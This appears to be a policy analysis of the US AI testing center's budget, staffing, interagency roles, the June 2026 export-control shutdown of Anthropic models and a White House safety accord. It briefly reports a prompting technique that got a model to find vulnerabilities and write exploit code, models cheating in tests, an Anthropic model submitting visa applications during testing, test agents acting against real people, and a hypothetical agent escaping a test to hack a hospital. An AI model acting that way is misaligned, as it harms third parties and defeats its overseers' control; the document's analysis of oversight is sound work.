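The limited version would cost $26 million. It would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. It would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries, or to help intelligence agencies decide what to look for in foreign AI projects. The president's 2027 request would roughly pay for this version.

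IFP's method is simple enough to check. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs. That makes about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% for other overheads. On top of that subtotal it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

total cost ≈ staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

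The result is about $454,000 per employee. At that rate, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and $26 million for about 57, while the center's $10 million appropriation pays for about 22. NIST requested $16.05 million and 34 new positions, or about $472,000 per position, which supports IFP's cost per person.

Staff and overheads make up about 85% of the $84 million, so the total depends mostly on the number of employees and the cost of each. Doubling the computing budget would add less than $6 million, while raising the cost per employee from $350,000 to $450,000 would bring the total to $108 million. IFP uses the same rate for every employee, which it says is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

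The number of people is the less certain of the two assumptions. IFP based its staffing estimate on conversations with evaluation organizations and comparisons with bodies such as UK AISI. That is a reasonable way to plan a new organization, but it means the similarity between IFP's $84 million and the British budget is not independent evidence that $84 million is the right amount. IFP also advocates for more funding, and was one of 26 organizations that signed an April letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking House appropriators to increase NIST's AI budget.

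The estimate is probably too low because IFP assumes that evaluations, once built, can run "for many years" without major updates. The center could then move the engineers who built them to other work. Cyber testing suggests that evaluations can become outdated much sooner. UK AISI's Cooling Tower range went from unsolved to solved in about a month. If tests become outdated that fast, the center would have to keep those engineers building new ones.

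IFP also expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do those well. It calls its staffing for research on backdoors conservative. But a government that wanted only a testing body could drop much of the $10.2 million for outreach and standards diplomacy. None of the $84 million is for compulsory testing, which was not among the center's tasks.

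The 8% for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year. UK AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its longest cyber tests. As a rough example, if tokens cost $2 per million on average, ten full-length attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $200,000 per model, or $4 million a year for 20 models. The budget would therefore cover a good deal of testing through developers' own services, but little research that involves training or modifying large models.

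### How other countries compare

The table shows each body's approximate capacity, with budgets in its own currency. The budgets cover different periods and activities, so the table is more useful for judging the bodies' general scale than for ranking them.

| Body | Money | Staff and computers |
|---|---|---|
| US center | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Perhaps 20 to 35 people on IFP's cost figures; rents cloud servers |
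| UK AISI | About £66 million a year (2025–26) | More than 100 technical staff; priority access to national supercomputers |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million in initial funding (2024) | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testers |
| Japan's institute | Part of its host agency's funding | About 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to double |
| South Korea's institute | Part of its host laboratory's funding | About 30 staff planned at its launch in 2024 |
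| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years (from 2024) | Works through existing research organisations |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million for its host research centre (from 2022) | University researchers |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million to set it up (announced 2025) | Staff in the industry department |
| India's institute | About ₹205 million for the safety part of the IndiaAI Mission (from 2024) | Projects at universities and other research bodies |

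Canada's share works out at about US$7 million a year. The US center has to follow the world's largest AI industry, but its budget is closer to Canada's than to Britain's.

Besides testing, UK AISI's budget pays for grants to outside researchers. In 2025 it and its partners launched a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The institute gets most of its computing power from elsewhere in government. The main public machine for AI research, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost about £225 million, more than three years of the institute's budget. UK AISI shares it with universities and companies.

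An evaluation body needs little computing power of its own to test a closed model, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Testers either pay for that use or get it free. They need their own chips to run large open-weight models, to retrain a model and find capabilities its safeguards were hiding, or to do original research. UK AISI does more original research than the US center, so it has more use for its own chips.

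The EU AI Office's headcount can overstate how many people evaluate AI, because many of its staff promote the use of AI, fund research or write guidance, and only part of the office examines the most capable models. In 2025 the office tried to buy some of the expertise it lacked by inviting bids for contracts to help it assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The contracts were worth about €9 million, almost as much as the US center's entire appropriation.

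### Why the British budget is "six times" or "eight times" as large

News reports put the British budget at about six to eight times the American one. ABC News describes the center's $10 million as about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The lower ratio includes the loan in the American budget. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is 8.6 times the $10 million appropriation but 5.7 times the $15 million total with the loan. Exchange rates account for some of the remaining variation, and the two countries' budget years start six months apart.

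The ratio of about eight is the better one to use now that the loan period has ended. It would fall to about three if Congress adopted the president's budget request for 2027.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its center if it gave the center the same share of the government budget as Britain gives its own. That looks too high. British public spending is about £1.35 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion, so a proportionate American budget would be around $340 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending. In any case, the cost of testing depends on the number of models and risks, neither of which grows in proportion to government spending.

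### Pay and hiring

Salaries are a problem even for a center that has money. Kratsios told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Senior researchers at the leading AI companies can make more than $1 million a year, including shares, while the ordinary federal scale stops at about $195,000.

NIST can already pay some people above the ordinary scale. IFP points to senior scientific posts and to the "excepted service", federal jobs outside the usual competitive hiring rules. The 15 special appointments in H.R. 9363 could pay up to about $290,000, the Vice President's salary on the official scale. Paying all 15 the maximum would add only about $1.4 million a year in salaries compared with paying them at the top of the ordinary scale.

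The cap of 15 therefore saves very little money, but it matters more as the center grows. Most of the staff could earn the higher rate in a center of 22 people, but only about one in twelve could in a center of 185, which would have to recruit many of its best engineers on ordinary terms. So Obernolte's two withdrawn amendments, to raise the budget and to remove the cap, made sense together.

Britain has handled this with an allowance for technical skills. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000, and the allowance accounted for more than half of the top figure. This is high for the British civil service but far below pay at leading AI companies, yet the institute has still hired from them. Some researchers evidently accept less money in return for access to classified information and a chance to influence policy. The US center could offer both,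 but in late 2026 it was recruiting without a permanent director.

Kratsios suggested "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. This would suit people who would take a pay cut for two years but not for a career. But the center would have to keep replacing staff who had just learned how its tests work, and some recruits would come from companies whose models they would be testing. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, so a researcher who still held shares in an AI company would have to sell them or avoid working on its models.

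Secondments are cheaper still. The center can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations, usually for up to two years, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The law doesn't cover ordinary companies, which avoids the worst conflicts of interest but excludes most people who have built a frontier model. Other agencies can also lend employees without charge, or pay the center for evaluations. IFP considers all of these stopgaps that could not support even its limited version.

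### Money from outside the annual budget

The Commerce Department could find money for the center without Congress. IFP suggests moving it from NIST's laboratories or using a departmental fund for one-off expenses, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year. The laboratories' funding, excluding projects earmarked by Congress, was $844 million in fiscal 2026, but the president's request would cut it to $729 million and the House bill to $725 million. A transfer to the center would come on top of any such cut, leaving less for work such as cybersecurity and basic measurement. The departmental fund could be used for equipment but is poorly suited to paying permanent staff.

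Congress could also create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that would raise money from companies, philanthropies and others to support the agency's work. The EPIC Act, introduced in the last Congress and again in this one, would set it up. IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for large fellowship programs and partnerships with industry while Congress continues to fund the core work. A foundation could make offers quickly, without waiting for the annual appropriation.

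A weakness of the plan is that the most obvious donors, the richest organizations with an interest in AI testing, are the companies whose models the center tests. The National Institutes of Health had this problem with its own foundation. In 2018 it cancelled a $100 million trial of the health effects of moderate drinking after finding that staff had sought money from the alcohol industry, which was paying for most of the trial through the foundation. Seeking that money was enough to discredit the trial, even without falsified results. A NIST Foundation could reduce the risk by refusing AI developers' money for anything connected with evaluations, or by pooling donations so that no donor could choose a project. Either rule would probably also mean that it raised less money.

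### Whether money or access is the tighter limit

More money would help the US center most with open-weight models, because only staff and computing power limit how many it can test and how thoroughly. Testing closed models also requires the developer's cooperation, which a larger budget can't secure. UK AISI has more than eight times the US center's funding, but it still could not see all the reasoning of the OpenAI models it checked for cheating.

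Other parts of the US government have had the same difficulty. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other vital systems, has a budget in the billions of dollars, but according to IFP it still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after the model's release.

But access is of little use without the staff to use it. If three developers each offered the center an unfiltered model for the two weeks before release, a team of about 22 would have to set up the tests, improve the models' performance and read thousands of pages of transcripts, while some of its members were busy writing standards. The team would probably have to examine one model properly and give the other two a quick check.

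The US center is probably limited more by money than by access at present. It already has agreements with leading American developers, but its funding has not grown in three years. UK AISI can afford a large technical staff, so it is more likely to be limited by what developers let it see and how long before release they let it start work. A legal right of access for both bodies would help UK AISI sooner, because the US center would first have to hire people to use it.

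Money can also improve access indirectly. Developers have a reason to share models with testers who find vulnerabilities for them, as UK AISI has for OpenAI and Anthropic. A better-staffed US center could offer the same service, though a developer could still withhold a model it expected to do badly.

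## How US federal agencies divide the work on advanced AI

Eight agencies and White House offices share most of the US government's work on advanced AI. The US center tests models, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as a serious cyber risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, is the only one of the eight to have used legal power to restrict a released model. This division of labor comes from executive orders, memoranda and personal influence, not statute, and it shifted several times during 2026.

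### The agencies and their jobs

| Body | Main work on advanced AI | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| US center (part of NIST, in the Commerce Department) | Tests American models by agreement, evaluates foreign ones, drafts guidance on testing | None |
| Rest of NIST | Risk framework; standards for cybersecurity, encryption and agent identity | None |
| BIS (Commerce Department) | Export controls, mostly on chips | Can require a license before a company exports a product or shares it with foreigners |
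| NSA (Defense Department) | Classified cyber benchmark; help for companies that want to protect their technology | None under the June 2026 order |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security Department) | Defends civilian federal networks, advises operators of power grids, hospitals and the like | None; its binding directives apply to federal agencies |
| Treasury Department | Clearinghouse for software flaws; joint lead on the benchmark | None under the June 2026 order |
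| Energy Department and its laboratories | Weapons expertise, supercomputers, classified facilities | None |
| White House science office | Advises the president on AI policy | None |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Coordinates cyber policy; led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order | None |

Treasury had little to do with AI policy until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks that same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Treasury is responsible for the security of the financial sector, so it had reason to worry about the model. As of June, there was little public information about which Treasury offices would do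 the new work or how many people they had.

NSA has far more technical depth, because it spies on foreign networks and protects classified American ones. In a memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, the president directed NSA's AI Security Center to help willing companies guard against theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The help could include joint attack exercises, staff vetting and stronger data center security. The AI Security Center also works with the US center on evaluations.

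CISA is badly placed to take on more work. Horizon reported in June that the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

The Energy Department may be the most underused of these bodies. Its weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified buildings and weapons experts. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, named the department as one agency that could test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. NSPM-11 calls for the department to help with secure computing facilities and an AI "test range".

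A single AI finding about encryption can involve two agencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December 2026, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, NSA urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography. NSA sets requirements for classified networks, while NIST writes the encryption standards that civilian agencies and most companies use. Those roles are decades old and both agencies know where the boundary lies, but no similar division exists yet for testing AI models.

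### The interagency testing taskforce

In an earlier attempt to organize the testing, the Commerce Department set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, with the US center as chair. Its members came from the Defense Department (including NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. Under this sensible plan, the center would deal with the developers, and the other agencies would supply knowledge that the center lacked or could not hold.

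The taskforce continued after the change of president. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news report from May 2026, said it would examine leading companies' models before deployment for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under the center's oversight. The report presented the taskforce as new, though it was 18 months old, which suggests the public had heard little about it.

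The TRAINS taskforce's present role is unclear. The executive order of June 2026 gave the lead on cyber testing to three other agencies, two of which had joined the taskforce, and left out TRAINS itself. The taskforce may still coordinate biological and chemical testing, which the order does not cover, or it may do little in practice.

### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of section 2 is about defending government networks, but it also gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding software flaws and releasing fixes. The administration launched the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days late, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Initiative implementing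 AI cybersecurity clearinghouse rules under Executive Order*. The law firm K&L Gates noted in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that companies have no duty to report anything to it.

Section 3 deals with the models themselves. Treasury, NSA and CISA share the lead, and had 60 days to set up the process.

They first had to build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer with a promising new model can then ask the government whether the model qualifies.

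NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. "Determination" could mean the threshold, the decision on a particular model, or both. Horizon takes it to include the decision on a particular model.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a step that comes before a public launch. For example, a developer that planned to give the model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March could give the government access from 30 January, and might not release it to the public until April or later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered only two days would still be within the order's terms.

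The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic had already done something similar in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners.

The order includes no instructions for what to do if the tests go badly. Under clause 3(c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but this limit applies only to that section. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

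NIST's part is small. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The order does not name the US center, even though the center already had agreements with the main developers and had been testing their models for cyber abilities. Horizon reports that some observers were surprised, and that OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued for giving the center a bigger role.

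The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, raises more practical problems. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing funding, and Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

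### Whether NSA should set and apply the threshold

Engineers usually try to have different people write a test and certify the result. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the order gives both jobs to the NSA's director and leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. A badly chosen threshold could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one without anyone outside a small group knowing.

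Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centers have staff with security clearances and secure buildings, and they don't take money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none and a company that gets a powerful model early gains an advantage over its competitors.

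There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Developers may train on published questions, and realistic cyber tasks may include unpatched software vulnerabilities or reveal which attack methods American intelligence knows about. If the threshold were public, foreign governments would also know roughly what the United States considers dangerous. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* contains the same argument the British government made in 2023, that companies cannot replace a state's access to classified information.

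These arguments support keeping the tests secret, but they are much weaker support for letting one agency run them unchecked, since a cleared outsider could examine the benchmark without publishing it. Liu's proposal therefore answers most of the criticism with little loss of secrecy. However, the research centers would be less independent of NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers, because they depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes NSA.

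NSA also has its own interest in a model that finds unknown software flaws, because it breaks into foreign computers. That interest may affect how it uses early access. A civilian tester would not have the same interest, but would depend on NSA for much of the secret material.

### How export controls took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the government.

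On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all exports of both models and to cut off access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

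The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to named Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found that the department had used this method before, but never so broadly. Lutnick's stated reason, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models.

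Lawyers disputed whether the letter applied. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ legal basis for ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*, argued that using a model through a website is not an "export", because the software stays on the company's servers. No court settled the point. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access (*Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

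The answer to the second question seems to have been yes. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose in the dispute, but it named the models, and other people could test all of them.

The ban ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls completely. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their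 safeguards, along with computing power for testing.

The US center took part throughout but had little influence on the original decision. Transformer reported that the center's staff appeared to have tested the model a few days before the ban and that the center's head, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. The decision resulted from a struggle among people the president listens to, including Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

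The center's tests may have counted for more in the negotiations. Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the center thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the ban. Outsiders can't compare this with the center's own account, because the administration had stopped it from publishing assessments that month. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The center was not set up to assess that risk, which is a separate question from how strong a safeguard is.

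OpenAI faced similar but milder restrictions. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that officials had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a news summary, called this preview "government-mandated". OpenAI may have seen the request as little different from an order after what had happened to Anthropic.

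### The unpublished August framework

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework required by section 3 by its 1 August deadline. The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

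The legal group Protect Democracy filed a records request for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). The legal authority matters because a company that wants to challenge a decision has to know which law the government is relying on.

Even the framework's scope is uncertain. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes covered models as general-purpose systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. That sounds wider than the order, which concerns only cyber abilities, but outsiders cannot check the description against the framework's text. The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret hardly apply to the framework. A document about how to submit a model, who may look at it and how long they have would be of little use to an attacker, but it would help a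 small developer that officials did not invite to the meeting.

Companies' behavior may matter more than the order's text. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The order rules out using section 3 to create a licensing system, but after the events of June, developers still have good reason to wait for a signal from the White House.

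### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, whose AI division is xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

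- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The design closely resembles the way listed companies check their accounts, but federal law requires those companies' auditors to register with an oversight board that inspects their work. The accord has no such board and creates no legal duties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

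A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* names the force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

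The Force's first act was to tell developers to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traced this instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The Force then held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's outside science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

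Its leaders have also divided some work among themselves. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

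A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor it chooses and pays. No federal agency licenses AI auditors or sets a standard for their work. The US center has relevant experience but no role in any of the dated commitments. Ferguson's commission might have some leverage, since it can sue companies that deceive consumers and has used that power against firms that broke their own published privacy promises. But it is doubtful that breaking a promise to the president would count as deceiving consumers.

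### Overlaps and gaps

The US center and a group made up of NSA, CISA and Treasury now both run cyber tests. The center tests models under its voluntary agreements, and the group runs a classified benchmark. Some duplication is useful because two teams using different tasks can catch each other's mistakes. But developers have a limited number of engineers to help testers, and if the teams disagreed about a model, NSA would decide whether it was covered.

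Incident reports overlap more awkwardly. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and used an unknown software flaw to get into a hospital's computers, the developer would report the escape to Michael's system. The flaw would belong in Treasury's clearinghouse, the hospital would ask CISA for help, and the FBI would investigate the break-in. NIST, which is revising its guidance on incidents, would also want the details. Neither the order nor the accord settles which of them takes charge, and the first few hours would matter a lot in an incident moving at machine speed.

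Biology is the most worrying gap. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is based on cyber abilities alone, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave a novice real help with a pathogen. The center can test for that, and the Energy Department's laboratories could help, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether such a model is too dangerous to release, and the accord leaves the monitoring to the companies.

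No agency is clearly responsible for loss of control either. The center does some related work, and the Force has asked for a report on the subject, but no agency has a standing duty to find out whether a new model will evade its operators' control.

No federal agency has general authority to stop a release. Export controls apply to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. The same controls might not stop the next model, because a company with good identity checks could keep serving every American customer, including any who wanted to attack a hospital.

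IFP has recommended that the White House give each agency clear responsibilities. The Force could do so before its 120 days run out, but none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses both the US center and BIS.

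## Independence, publication and where the US center should sit

In 2026 the White House removed a new head of the US center after four days, officials told the center to stop publishing its test reports, and its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. No law prevented these actions. UK AISI has no stronger legal protection, yet it publishes much of what it finds. An evaluator's findings also need protection from developers, because a developer that dislikes a report can give the evaluator less access to its next model.

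### The US record from April to November 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the center in April and lost the job four days later. The Hill attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) described a change of plan. The article originally said Burns would leave the center altogether, but a correction withdrew that statement.

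Someone who has just left Anthropic has a conflict of interest when testing Anthropic's models. Federal ethics rules usually address this by barring new officials for a year from matters that involve a former employer. That would have been awkward for the head of such a small center, but a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models. Removing the head was a much more drastic remedy, and press reports linked it to the administration's quarrel with the company, not to ethics rules.

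Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the center that month: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to a senior Commerce official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Later that month, the department removed the details from its website without explanation. The testing continued, but outsiders lost an official description of what the companies had agreed to.

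The center stopped publishing reports in June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names Cairncross as one of those officials. If the Commerce official's account is right, Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help run the center about two months earlier.

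The halt was partial. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it. UK AISI and CAISI released joint results on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. NIST also kept publishing draft guidance on running tests. But ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped making its research public.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. Some members of Congress believe the White House forced Fall out, while The Hill reported that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is correct. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center while continuing to run NIST. In early November the center still had no permanent head.

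In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement.

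An informal arrangement is hard to oversee. Formally, the center is still part of NIST and answers to Lutnick. If a White House aide asked the center's staff to soften a finding, there might be no written instruction for Congress or an inspector general to discover.

### The case for secrecy

When the Journal asked about the June halt, a White House spokeswoman said only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

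There are reasonable arguments for holding some results back. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker. Developers may also share more with a tester that doesn't publish. After the June order, the center could have contradicted the government by calling a model dangerous when NSA had decided, on classified evidence, that it was not covered.

The danger to the public justifies leaving out attack methods and test questions, but not withholding whole reports. UK AISI had already published Mythos Preview's hacking scores in April and May, so the US center kept little secret by staying silent. The argument about developers' trust hardly applies to open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and test.

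Selective publication can also mislead the public even when every report is accurate. Suppose the center tested ten Chinese models and found seven well behind the best American ones and three that had caught up. If officials released only the seven reports, readers would believe the United States had a safe lead. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but readers can't rule it out while officials can block reports, so the center's findings lose credibility even when nothing has been withheld.

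When an evaluator doesn't publish its results, the company it tested may be the only public source for them. For example, Anthropic was the only public source for the center's opinion of Anthropic's safeguards.

### What Congress asked

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the issue first. On 30 June he asked for the center's work to be made public again "to the extent possible". In his letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that other researchers build on the center's results and that its report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid them. He accepted that foreign theft and sabotage were real risks and wanted the NSA and the center to work together. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick, whose department includes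 the center.

Democrats followed in August with broader questions. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), went to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. The senators evidently could not tell who was in charge. They asked how the administration judged a model's risk to national security and complained of "opaque standards" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

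Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for the specific reasons behind the departures, the missing agreement details and the publication halt, and gave him until 1 September to reply (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also noted that the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the center to study that subject and to publish "as appropriate". Security concerns don't easily explain why it stopped, since knowing that a chatbot repeats Communist Party positions doesn't help anyone attack a network.

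The administration has also resisted disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy sued for documents on the unpublished testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents anyway.

### Why UK AISI can publish from inside a ministry

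UK AISI is a unit inside a government department, and ministers could order it to stop publishing at any time. It also needs developers' consent to test closed models in depth. Yet it has published hacking scores for named American models and for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it has reported cheating by the models it tests. The best evidence of its candour is its report on its own accident in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests took action against real people and organisations.

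Transformer attributes much of UK AISI's influence to the people who work there. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and its findings inform regulation. It also has more than three times as many staff as the US center. Developers have a reason to cooperate because UK AISI finds vulnerabilities they can fix.

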